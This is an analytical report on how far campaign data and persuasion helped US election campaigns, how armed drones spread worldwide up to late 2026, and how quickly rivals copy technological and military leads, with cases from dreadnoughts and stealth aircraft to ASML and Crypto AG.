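The Republican committee's report claimed that the Democrats had used technology to turn out "their margin of victory" in 2012. Kreiss warns that defeated parties want to believe such explanations because they offer something to fix. Rove was more doubtful, and supposed that the data might have been worth two percentage points to Obama, enough to win Florida, Ohio and Virginia with their 60 electoral votes. But Obama won 332 electoral votes, so without those 60 he would still have had 272, more than the 270 he needed.

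Hersh's research suggests that the Democrats had less exclusive information than people thought. Obama's campaign concentrated on young voters partly because their age was in the public record. It did not target calls to people with advanced degrees or supporters of gay marriage, because no list identified them. Consumer data predicted political views much less well than public records did. Hersh (2015) adds in *Voters Perceived in Social Networks and Consumer Files* that public records were a poor guide to which voters a campaign could persuade. Republicans could get the same public records, so the most useful part of the voter file was never exclusive.

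Finding persuadable voters helps only if a campaign can persuade them. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, in which campaigns contacted some voters and left a comparable group alone. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in a general election was zero. Some contacts changed minds months before the vote, but the effect wore off by election day. Kalla and Broockman think by then most voters have heard the arguments they care about and follow their party.

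This is stronger than the older argument that two equally good campaigns cancel each other out. The opposing campaign could not have targeted only the voters in the experimental group, so it could not have hidden an effect this way. Campaign data is still useful because campaigns can raise turnout, where support scores help most. The experiments also produced much less evidence on online advertising than on letters, calls and visits, so we can conclude little from them about Trump's Facebook spending.

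A campaign can sometimes do better by running early experiments to find out which voters respond. Kalla and Broockman report in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* that the canvassing group Working America used this method to choose voters in one state, and gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than it would have by relying on polls and intuition. The effect was large, but the method worked only in some elections and takes a lot of money and skill. If either party had a valuable edge in persuasion, it probably came more from such experiments, which have to be repeated for each election, than from a bigger database.

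Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Trump in 2016, became famous for claiming a much larger edge. It combined voter files and consumer data with personality predictions for about 30 million American voters. The predictions came from a researcher's Facebook app. About 300,000 people used the app, but it also collected data on their friends, bringing the total to as many as 87 million people. Many people concluded that the company had a uniquely powerful way to manipulate voters.

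Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), examined the company's computers and more than 300,000 documents and found little that was unique. The company had bought most of its data from commercial suppliers and analysed it mainly with free, widely used software. It appeared to have exaggerated when it advertised "5,000 data points" on each of 230 million adults. The Facebook data was harder for a rival to get, but the regulator could not determine whether any particular campaign had used it. The regulator also thought the company's predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data it had not used to build its models. Some of the company's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what its leaders were telling the public.

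## How did armed drones spread beyond the first states to use them?

The United States first fired on an enemy from an armed drone in November 2001, in Afghanistan. For the next ten years, Israel and Britain were the only other countries with armed drones. By November 2026, more than 50 countries had large armed drones, and militias and terrorist groups were attacking with much cheaper ones.

### What officials expected

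Unlike General Groves with the atomic bomb, American officials did not claim that the United States would remain the only country with armed drones. In *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy* (Brennan, 2012), President Obama's counterterrorism adviser said that many more nations were seeking the technology and that "more will succeed in acquiring it". He also warned that American drone strikes were setting precedents, and that some of the countries that followed them would not share American interests.

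The United States hoped to limit the spread of armed drones by restricting exports. *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation* (Zenko and Kreps, 2014) describes the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding agreement among 34 countries. Members should refuse almost all exports of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The United States sold such drones to close allies but turned down Pakistan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

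Refusing a sale denies a country the weapon only if it can't build one or buy one elsewhere. Zenko and Kreps wrote that controls would be pointless if drone technology spread easily, but they thought the barriers were high. They had some evidence, since Russia, France and Italy had advanced aircraft industries and had still failed to build anything like the American system. But they noted that China and Israel, which had not joined the agreement, were already exporting drones. Some officials had a separate reason to refuse sales, as they feared that exceptions for drones would weaken the rules on missiles that can carry nuclear weapons.

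All three countries had armed drones within two years of that report, according to *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a list by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK. The UAE acquired Chinese Wing Loong drones in 2015. Pakistan announced its first strike in September 2015, using a drone that analysts suspect it built under Chinese licence. Turkey's army received its first Turkish-designed Bayraktar TB2 in March 2016 and was using it against Kurdish fighters by September.

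### How far they have spread

Only three countries had armed drones before 2011, and 18 more obtained them between 2011 and 2019 (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, 2020). Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) counted 48 countries in March 2025, and the group's November 2026 list has 54. A few entries are doubtful. Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its drones from service, and foreigners may be flying the ones in Libya and Somalia. The two sources may also use slightly different definitions, but the spread clearly sped up after 2019.

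China was the first big alternative supplier. It delivered 163 strike-capable drones between 2008 and 2018, according to CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*. Turkey had overtaken it by 2021, helped by the record of its TB2 drone in Libya, Ukraine and the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. Turkey has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones since the start of 2021. Iran has sold fewer large drones but has supplied one-way drones, which explode on their target, to Russia, to Hezbollah in Lebanon and to the Houthis in Yemen.

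Armed groups were slower to start. Hezbollah sent four Iranian-made drones towards Israel in 2006, and none succeeded. The researcher Håvard Haugstvedt recorded 1,122 drone attacks by armed groups between 2006 and 2023, and all but 13 came after 2016. The Islamic State carried out most of the 252 attacks in 2017, as it defended Mosul and Raqqa. The number fell to 35 the next year, then rose unevenly to a record 265 in 2023.

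More recent counts include armed groups as well as governments. *No Monopoly Left* (2026), by the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, reports 484 drone strikes in conflicts across 13 African countries in 2024. In Sudan's civil war, drone strikes have killed at least 2,200 people since 2023, about 80% of them in 2025. One side, the Rapid Support Forces, has no air force and gets its drones from abroad, allegedly mostly from the UAE. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, finds in its review of 2025, *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, that countries are making and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before.

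### Reapers and cheap drones

Much of this spread involved a different technology from the one the United States started with. Before an American strike in Yemen or Somalia, intelligence staff look for a target using informants, intercepted messages and aerial images. A crew then flies a large drone, such as the Reaper, over the area by satellite link. The drone can film for up to 14 hours without refuelling while analysts study the video. If a bystander walks into the blast area after the crew fires a missile, the crew can still steer the missile away.

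High-end drones need extensive support. Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, estimate that a single one needs 300 to 600 skilled ground staff and that a military communications satellite programme costs billions of dollars. The United States also needed airfields near its targets, including some in Djibouti, Ethiopia and the Seychelles.

Cheap armed drones need little supporting infrastructure or staff. In its basic form, the Iranian-designed Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch and explodes there. It can't follow a person in a car, but it can hit a fixed target such as a power station, and it needs no runway to return to and no analysts to watch its video. For closer targets, a soldier can steer a small drone into a vehicle using its camera feed, or drop a grenade from a hobby drone, as the Islamic State did. Hobby drones improved quickly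 without any military spending. The Chinese company DJI's own specifications show the longest range of its drones rising from about 1 kilometre in 2013 to 20 kilometres in 2023.

The Turkish TB2 is somewhere in between. It fires missiles and flies home like a Reaper, but costs much less. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six, or roughly $16 million each, including weapons, maintenance and training. Canada is paying $1.8 billion for eleven SkyGuardians, the newer version of the Reaper, or about $160 million each, including ground stations and initial weapons. The contracts don't cover quite the same things, but that can't explain all of a tenfold difference. The TB2 also arrives sooner. Niger received its TB2s six months after signing, while Canada expects to wait more than four years.

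Countries could start using drones before training their own crews by relying on contractors. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and used them in a war that autumn, so soon that Turkish contractors may have flown them. Poland leased Reapers that contractors would operate at first. Trump's 2016 campaign similarly relied on experts from Facebook and other companies to make up for its small staff.

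### Did the sceptics get it wrong?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli's *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) disputed the common view that military hardware spreads easily. They argued that a country with drones but no satellites, analysts or experience was like one with trains but no railways. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), they predicted that drone warfare was "unlikely to spread quickly" and that only the richest and most advanced countries could use drones to change the global balance of power. They also thought that mortars and car bombs were much better value for terrorists than drones.

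Michael Horowitz, whom people often cite against the Gillis, agreed with them on a good deal. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann wrote that almost a dozen states had armed drones and that more were racing to get them. They expected states to use drones against terrorists and domestic opponents, but not to decide wars with other states, because air defences could shoot drones down. The Gillis cited the article in support of their own view. The two sides disagreed mainly about how many countries would find a less capable drone worth having.

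| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Brennan, 2012: more nations will acquire armed drones | Right, though it came without a number or date |
| Zenko and Kreps, 2014: other countries will mostly strike at home or across a border | Mostly right, with exceptions such as the UAE's strikes in Libya |
| Gilli and Gilli, 2016: drone strikes will not proliferate | Wrong |
| The Diplomat, 2016: armed groups get better value from mortars and car bombs | Doubtful, given about 1,100 drone attacks in the next seven years |
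| Horowitz and colleagues, 2016: drones will not decide wars between states | Right about large drones in Ukraine, disputed for Nagorno-Karabakh |

The Gillis were right that large drones are hard to build. India worked on one for more than a decade before ending the project in January 2024. Indonesia abandoned its project in 2022 after at least seven years. Both turned to foreign suppliers. Countries that owned drones did not always use them well, either. By 2019, crashes and maintenance problems had reportedly left Iraq with only one working Chinese CH-4, and Jordan was so unhappy with its six CH-4s that it put them up for sale.

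But the Gillis overestimated how much these difficulties would slow the spread, because one successful manufacturer can supply dozens of countries. They wrote in May 2016 that Turkey had not managed to produce its own version of the Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, but the Turkish army had received its first TB2s two months earlier. They also measured other countries against the American way of using drones. A government can do without most of the American system if it is fighting rebels who have no air defences and are a few hundred kilometres from its capital. Burkina Faso and Mali have used TB2s this way, killing many civilians.

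The Gillis defined "drone warfare" as using drones systematically enough to affect the outcome of battles, so they could reply that scattered strikes on rebels don't qualify. By that definition, far fewer countries have matched the United States. But the people who worried about the spread of drones also worried about scattered strikes, and the distinction matters little to someone living under such strikes.

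The prediction about wars between states has held up better for large drones. In the first months of Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine used its TB2s extensively against advancing columns. Observers have confirmed the loss of at least eight, and TB2s have rarely been seen since August 2022. When American senators wanted to send Ukraine Reapers, US officials and Ukrainian pilots objected that Russia would shoot them down. Nagorno-Karabakh is harder to judge. Many experts credited Azerbaijan's victory there to drones, but Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined that war and the ones in Libya and Syria in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, and concluded that drones still depended on skilled people and other expensive weapons, and were vulnerable to jamming and air defences.

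Cheap drones have mattered far more in Ukraine than large ones. The Egmont Institute reports that drones now cause about three-quarters of Russian battlefield casualties, and that Ukraine expected to build seven million drones in 2026. Ukraine is not one of the richest or most advanced countries, so this counts against the Gillis' view of who could use drones to affect a major war. But it supports their view on organisation, because producing and using so many drones took a country fully mobilised for war.

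Some on the other side of the debate also underestimated the effect of drones on civil wars. In lecture slides, Kreps, who co-wrote the 2016 article with Horowitz, rated the likely consequences of drone proliferation "high" for counterterrorism and domestic repression but "low" for civil wars. The ratings were for the drones of the time, but governments flying much the same large drones caused some of the worst harm in Ethiopia and Sudan.

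### What the export limits changed

American export limits affected who sold armed drones more than who got them. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65% of the sales, China 26% and the United States 8%. CNAS thinks American restraint gave rise to the Chinese and Turkish competition. In its earlier *Proliferated Drones*, it argued that the restrictions held back American companies but did not stop the spread, because comparable drones were already on sale elsewhere.

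That explanation fits rich buyers such as the UAE best. The State Department did not approve a sale of Reapers to the UAE until 2020. The Biden administration then paused the sale, and by September 2022 Turkey had delivered 20 TB2s to the country. But the United States still sold few armed drones after it loosened its reading of the missile agreement in July 2020, and Niger and Burkina Faso could hardly have afforded Reapers. Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024) attributes the TB2's popularity to its performance in war and to rivals that generally cost more or perform worse.

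American export limits may have delayed some countries by a few years, since only about a dozen had armed drones by 2016. No one can know how many would have had them if the United States had sold freely. But the United States lost influence over how buyers used the weapons. American sales can include conditions on use and later checks, while Turkey imposes no human rights conditions on its military sales to African states, according to the Egmont Institute.

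Export rules based on weight and range were also easy to get around. General Atomics, which makes the Predator, designed a version for the UAE that stayed below the strictest limits, and hobby drones are far below those limits. The Islamic State's West African branch imports spare parts commercially and assembles its drones locally. Paterson and Khalil (2026) add in *The ungoverned sky* that 3D printing and freely available designs are making it easier to turn ordinary drones into weapons. SIPRI finds that existing agreements cover only part of the problem and that no binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones.

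### How far have defences caught up?

In early 2017 the Islamic State flew about 70 drones over Mosul in 24 hours, nearly halting the Iraqi advance. An American general recalled that the only available response was to fire rifles and machine guns at them. Defences have improved greatly since then, and Ukraine now stops most of the drones in far larger attacks.

In the last full week of November 2026, Ukraine stopped 91% of Russia's propeller-driven Shaheds and decoys, according to its General Staff. Russia has been switching to a faster, jet-powered Shahed, and Ukraine shot down only 77% of those. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, counts 255 jets that Ukraine failed to shoot down and about 70 of the others. These figures imply that Russia launched roughly 1,100 jets and 800 others.

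Ukraine seems to be catching up with Russia's jet-powered drones. *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports that about a third of them evaded interception in October. By 6 December Ukraine was shooting down 80%, according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, who still called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). These are Ukraine's own figures and cover only about two months, so the improvement may not last.

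Even a very good defence can be too expensive. If each drone costs c and the defender stops a share p of them, the attacker's cost for every drone that gets through is

c / (1 − p)

A Shahed drone costs roughly $50,000. If the defence stops 91% of them, the attacker has to spend about $560,000 to launch the eleven or so needed for one to get through. Stopping the other ten with Patriot missiles, at about $4 million each, costs the defender $40 million. Ukraine has therefore developed cheap interceptor drones, as Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) describe in *A war of drones*. An interceptor that costs less than a Shahed can give the defender the cost advantage, provided it is fast enough to catch one. Russia probably turned to jet-powered drones partly because they are harder to catch.

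The Gulf states had much better air defences than Ukraine when Iran attacked them in March 2026, but they relied heavily on expensive missiles. Less than two days into the war, American media reported worries about a shortage of interceptors. The UAE detected more than 1,000 Iranian drones in the first week of March. On 10 March a single drone started a fire at the industrial complex that houses the UAE's largest oil refinery, and the operator shut the refinery down as a precaution. Ukrainian specialists went to the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia to help with air defence, and to Jordan to help protect the bases of the United States, which had introduced armed drones 25 years earlier.

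Places far from any war are less prepared for drone attacks. Paterson and Khalil find that drone plots by domestic extremists have increased rapidly and that the rules for countering drones at home do not fit the threat. They recommend several layers of protection for civilian targets and critical infrastructure, because no single system is enough.

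## How fast do rivals usually catch up, and what makes some leads last?

The atomic bomb and the NSA's EternalBlue exploit are famous partly because their owners lost an exclusive edge, so they can't show how long such edges usually last. Economists have studied imitation in larger samples, mostly of commercial products, and found that rivals often catch up within a few years. But a few leads in weapons, manufacturing and intelligence have lasted for decades.

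### How soon do rivals find out?

In a survey published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how quickly their rivals learned what they were doing. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product worked within about a year of its launch.

Most of what rivals learn about a new technology doesn't require spying. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a review of research on companies that enter a market first, Lieberman and Montgomery (2012) list other ways the knowledge spreads, including workers who change jobs, customers who talk, plant tours, and rivals who take the product apart. Engineers also share know-how with each other. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that much of what they need is too specialised to have been published, so they can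 either work it out slowly or ask someone who already knows, often an engineer at a competitor.

Firms take longer to use a rival's idea than to hear about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that the most common delay before one firm cites another's work is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Ideas now cross borders faster than they used to. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from WIPO, the UN agency for patents and copyright, finds that the time before a patent gets its first foreign citation has halved in 50 years. In 1988 foreign citations took 12% longer than domestic ones, but by 2020 the difference had almost disappeared.

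### What copying costs

Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes an earlier study in which he and his colleagues examined 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. For each product, they compared the money and time that the innovator and a rival imitating it legally needed to get from the first research to the launch. On average, imitators spent 65% as much money as the innovator and took 70% as long.

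These averages can be combined with the survey's findings in a rough calculation. If the innovator takes T years from the start of research to launch, and a rival starts s years after the innovator did, then

innovator's lead = s + 0.7T − T = s − 0.3T

Suppose an innovator takes five years to develop a product and a rival needs three and a half years to copy it. A rival that starts 18 months into the project, when it hears about it, will launch at the same time as the innovator. A rival that waits until a year after the launch, when the details have leaked, will launch four and a half years after the innovator. When a rival starts therefore matters more than how fast it copies. In 1941, for example, the Soviet Union had a British report on how to build an atomic bomb, but it did not spend heavily on one until after Hiroshima.

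Individual products varied widely around the averages. For about half of them, imitation took either less than 40% of the time the innovator had needed or more than all of it. About one product in seven was no cheaper to copy than to develop, often because the innovator had know-how from years of making similar things. Mansfield notes that such know-how doesn't appear in patents.

Patents gave little protection. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and the firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11%. The increase was larger for drugs, about 30%, because a rival can often find out what is in a drug quickly and cheaply. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have helped imitators, because the innovator would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

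For 14 of the 48 products, nobody had produced an imitation yet, so the researchers relied on the innovators' own estimates, which Mansfield considered reliable. But General Groves also knew his project extremely well, and he greatly overestimated how long others would need to repeat it.

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the first sale and the arrival of the first competitors for 46 major new products in the United States. It fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Their data end in 1986, but Lieberman and Montgomery cite a later study which also found that competitors enter newer markets sooner. A competitor's first product may not be as good as the original, so these figures are closer to the time until a first copy than the time until equal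 use.

### Copied but still ahead

A company can lose its exclusive edge and still outsell its competitors for years. Earlier studies had found that companies that opened up a market kept an average share of about 30%. Golder and Tellis (1993) suspected in *Pioneer Advantage* that this figure was too high because the studies left out companies that had failed. One widely used database also let firms classify themselves, and 52% said they were pioneers.

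Golder and Tellis read hundreds of articles and books, many written when the products were new. In the 36 product categories with enough information, 47% of the pioneers had failed and only 11% still led the market. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, or 19% without the failures. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years. The mean was 12 years, because a few pioneers led for much longer.

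Most companies that held long leads were not the first to enter their markets. Of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 still led in 1983. Gillette started selling safety razors 27 years after the pioneer, and Kodak started selling cameras 49 years after, although people often cite the brands' long leads as proof that it pays to be first. On average, the companies that led a market while it was first growing quickly had entered 13 years after the pioneer, and only 8% of them later failed.

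Some of these results depend on how one defines a market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a latecomer because 3M was selling copying machines nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier, which they consider a separate market. The same problem comes up with weapons, since a country can be years behind in building a particular design of hydrogen bomb but only months behind in building any hydrogen bomb.

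More recent work by Golder and others covers leading brands in 125 categories between 1921 and 2010. Half of the leaders lost their position within 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and type of product, according to the Advertising Research Foundation's *Key Elements of Long-Term Market Leadership*. In the Tuck School of Business's *A Few Words On…Brand Leadership*, Golder says a leader in a mature market should expect to stay there for 11 to 16 years, or less if it sells technology. Huff and Robinson (1994) studied 34 kinds of frequently purchased consumer goods and found that the second company to enter needed more than two decades to eliminate the pioneer's market share advantage.

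A commercial lead can therefore outlast exclusivity by ten years or more, partly because customers stick with a familiar brand. But an army has no similar advantage when its enemy has the same weapon.

### Decades between countries

Studies that compare countries give much longer delays. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies, including railways, telephones and computers, and found an average delay of 45 years after invention. They inferred each country's adoption date from the shape of the growth curve because records of first use are often missing. In their model, use grows very quickly just after a technology arrives and then more steadily, so the bend in the curve indicates roughly when the country started.

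*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) later estimated an average of 42 years for 25 technologies. The newest estimate, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo), is an average of 41 years for 31 technologies. The figures for individual technologies range from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 51 for the telephone, 14 for personal computers, and two for 4G mobile networks.

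Technologies clearly spread between countries faster than they used to, but these numbers make the speedup look larger than it is. Fink and colleagues count 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009 but electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973, so the 37-year average for electric cars includes decades when hardly anyone could buy one. Their data also end in 2023, so no country could have a recorded delay of more than 14 years for 4G.

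The 41-year average is also a poor guide to how long a leader can stay ahead of its strongest rival. Most of the countries in these studies were not trying to compete with the inventor, and many were too poor to buy the technology. On the other hand, adopting a technology is easier than learning to make it. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, but almost none of those countries could have built it.

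Countries also differ in how heavily they use a technology once they have it. Developing economies on average use the 31 technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology shrank by about 4% a year. At that rate, half the gap remains after 17 years. The gap closed three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones.

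Fink and colleagues find that differences between technologies explain about twice as much of the variation in delays as differences between countries do. If that also holds for rivals with similar means, forecasters should pay more attention to the technology than to who is trying to copy it.

### Money and organisation

Under Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, a military innovation that mainly costs money should spread quickly among rich countries. If armed forces must also reorganise to use it, fewer countries will adopt it, and those that do will keep their edge for longer. Horowitz judges an organisation's ability to change by how narrowly it defines its main task, how much it experiments and how old it is, since older organisations tend to find change harder.

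The battleship *Dreadnought* fits the theory fairly well. Britain commissioned it in December 1906 with ten heavy guns, while earlier battleships usually had four. Germany commissioned its first comparable ship, *Nassau*, less than three years later, in October 1909. Germany already had the shipyards and gunmakers, and its navy already planned to fight in lines of battleships, so it mainly needed money.

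HMS Dreadnought also made Britain's large fleet of older battleships less valuable. Military Strategy Magazine calls this the "Dreadnought effect", in which a new weapon most reduces the value of the existing weapons of the country that introduces it. Britain then had to outbuild Germany almost from scratch. It went to war in 1914 with 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, but that lead came from its larger budget, not from any secret in the design.

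The aircraft carrier required much more reorganisation. Britain commissioned *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, in September 1918, and the United States and Japan both had carriers by the end of 1922. Britain then fell behind. The Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades and gave them low priority, while the American and Japanese navies ran their own air arms and practised attacking with many planes at once. In 1941 Japan grouped its large carriers into a single striking force, which attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

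Few countries have matched American carriers since the Second World War. The United States commissioned *Forrestal*, the first of its very large carriers for jets, in 1955. No other country had a carrier of similar size with catapults to launch its aircraft until China commissioned *Fujian* in November 2025. This 70-year lead fits the theory's prediction for ships so expensive and difficult to operate.

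But the Soviet Union may have had little use for carriers of its own. It expected to fight mainly in Europe and planned to sink American carriers with submarines and missiles. If so, neither money nor organisation explains why it didn't copy them.

### Have weapons become harder to copy?

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) offers a different explanation for why some military leads last. It argues that modern weapons have become so complex that followers have largely lost the advantage of being able to copy what the leader had to discover. Many scholars had believed that trade and the Internet were increasing that advantage.

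An engineer can take apart a simple machine and see what each part does, but a modern fighter has a huge number of parts that affect each other. Changing the engine may also change the heat on the skin, the shape of the air intake and how well radar can detect the plane. By a common American estimate, software performed 8% of a fighter's functions in 1960 and 80% in 2000. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis write that an extremely small mistake can make the whole aircraft fail or leave it open to enemy countermeasures. A follower can't learn from a stolen drawing which of thousands of details matter, or how the original team fixed the problems it ran into.

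*Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) tests the argument on Germany's attempt to match British battleships from 1890 to 1915 and China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. Germany succeeded quickly, while China was still struggling in 2018. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, the Gilli brothers said China should have been an easy case for imitation because it had invested heavily, traded widely and stolen a great deal of information.

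Horowitz's theory and the Gillis' argument both explain why Germany matched the *Dreadnought* so quickly, so that case can't be used to choose between them. The history of carriers supports Horowitz's theory, since Britain knew how to build them and still fell behind navies that were better organised. China struggled to match stealth aircraft despite having plenty of money and an air force that already flew fighters, which supports the Gillis' argument. Both explanations are probably partly right.

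The political scientist Robert Farley wrote in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) that if the brothers are right, the advantage of being first in military technology may be growing. But he also objected, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), that although China was behind the United States in stealth, it was ahead of everyone else. If copying saved no time, it would be hard to explain how China overtook Russia and Europe.

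*Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbed foreign technology. It also agrees with Gilli and Gilli that advanced technologies are hard to copy. A country can therefore build most of its forces through imitation and still be unable to match the leader's best weapons. In a paper for the NATO Defense College, Gilli and Gilli apply their argument especially to ships and aircraft that have to operate against capable opponents. Most of the drones that have spread widely don't have to operate against such opponents.

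### Six leads that lasted

| Lead | Duration | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| American stealth aircraft | about 33 years, 1983 to 2017 | complexity and tacit skill |
| American, British and French airliner engines | since about 1970, still holding | tacit skill and constant improvement |
| ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography | since 2010, still holding | supply chain, cost and export limits |
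| American long-range precision strike | about 25 years, 1991 to 2015 | cost and supporting systems |
| Ultra | 1940 to 1945, with gaps | Germany's trust in its cipher machine |
| Crypto AG | 1970 to 2018 | customers' trust in their supplier |

The F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, entered American service in 1983. Its designers relied on a theory of how radar waves scatter from edges that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in 1962, but the Soviet Union never built such an aircraft. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in 1999, and foreign engineers very probably studied the wreckage. Even so, China's J-20 stealth fighter did not enter service until 2017, 34 years after the F-117.

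The lead was only about 12 years if one counts from the F-22, a more comparable American fighter that entered service in 2005. China started work on its stealth fighter in the late 1990s and took roughly 20 years, compared with 24 for the F-22. So it copied slowly, as the Gillis would expect, but a good part of the 33 years passed before it seriously tried. China has now built hundreds of J-20s. Outsiders can't easily judge how good the planes are, since the planes have never fought an American fighter.

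Early jet engines were easy to copy. Britain sold the Soviet Union several dozen in 1946 and 1947, and within about two years Soviet factories were producing a version that powered the MiG-15 fighter. Modern engines are much harder to copy. Their turbine blades work in gas hotter than the metal's melting point, so manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal with tiny channels for cooling air. A rival can cut a blade open and analyse the alloy, but it won't learn from this how to cast thousands with very few defects.

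China began developing its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s and did not produce it in large numbers until around 2010. Its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from an American-French company. Airlines want proof that an engine will run safely for tens of thousands of hours, which a newcomer can't get quickly. Meanwhile, the established makers keep improving their designs using what they learn from engines already flying.

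**Chip lithography.** ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine produces the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second with a laser, and extremely smooth mirrors direct it onto the chip. ASML delivered its first machines to customers in 2010, but chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until 2019. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, gave up on it.

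A rival has to match ASML's suppliers as well as ASML. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, two German companies that each spent many years learning to make them. The Dutch government has also refused to let ASML sell these machines to China, so Chinese engineers can't easily buy one and take it apart. By late 2025 they had reportedly built a prototype that produced the right light but had not yet made working chips. Chinese chipmakers have partly got around the problem by using older machines and printing each layer in several steps, which costs more.

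**Precision strike.** The United States used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam from 1968, and the Soviet Union had its own within about a decade. The American lead lasted longer in finding distant targets and hitting them reliably, which took satellites, reconnaissance aircraft, communications and a great deal of money. The United States did this in Iraq in 1991, though fewer than one in ten of the bombs it dropped there were guided. Russia showed a similar ability in 2015, when its ships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria about 1,500 kilometres away.

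By then, cheap electronics and satellite navigation had made accurate weapons available to much poorer countries. Brow notes that opponents had also reduced the American edge without matching it, by keeping American forces at a distance. A short-range guided bomb is of little use if the aircraft carrying it can't get close to its target.

Ultra, Britain's wartime intelligence from German ciphers, gave an edge that lasted only because the Germans believed that nobody could break their Enigma cipher. Germany could have ended that edge within weeks by changing its machines. When the Germans became suspicious, they usually blamed spies or radar. The British protected the secret by sending a reconnaissance aircraft to "find" a convoy they already knew about from decrypted messages, so that the convoy's crew would have another explanation for the attack.

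Britain's edge in reading German ciphers was fragile. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Britain could not read their messages for about ten months. Like Germany, Britain was also relying on a cipher its enemy could read. German codebreakers read the Allied convoy cipher until the Allies replaced it in June 1943. Britain kept Ultra, the intelligence it gained from codebreaking, secret from the public until 1974.

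The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought it in 1970 and had it sell many customers machines with weaknesses the agencies could exploit. The German service left in the early 1990s, but the CIA kept control until 2018, so the edge lasted 48 years. Journalists revealed the full story in 2020.

The edge also survived several warnings. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying, but reportedly resumed buying soon after his release. Customers had little way to check the machines, and a Swiss supplier seemed neutral. The Soviet Union and China never trusted the company enough to buy from it, so this very long edge did not cover America's strongest rivals.

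### The missile gap

After underestimating how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, American officials greatly overestimated how soon it would build up its missile force. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets had the technical and industrial ability to deploy 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, warned of a "missile gap".

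By September 1961 the agencies had spy satellite photographs and cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was lower still, and the United States already had more. The Soviets' first missile was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so they deployed only a handful while they worked on better ones.

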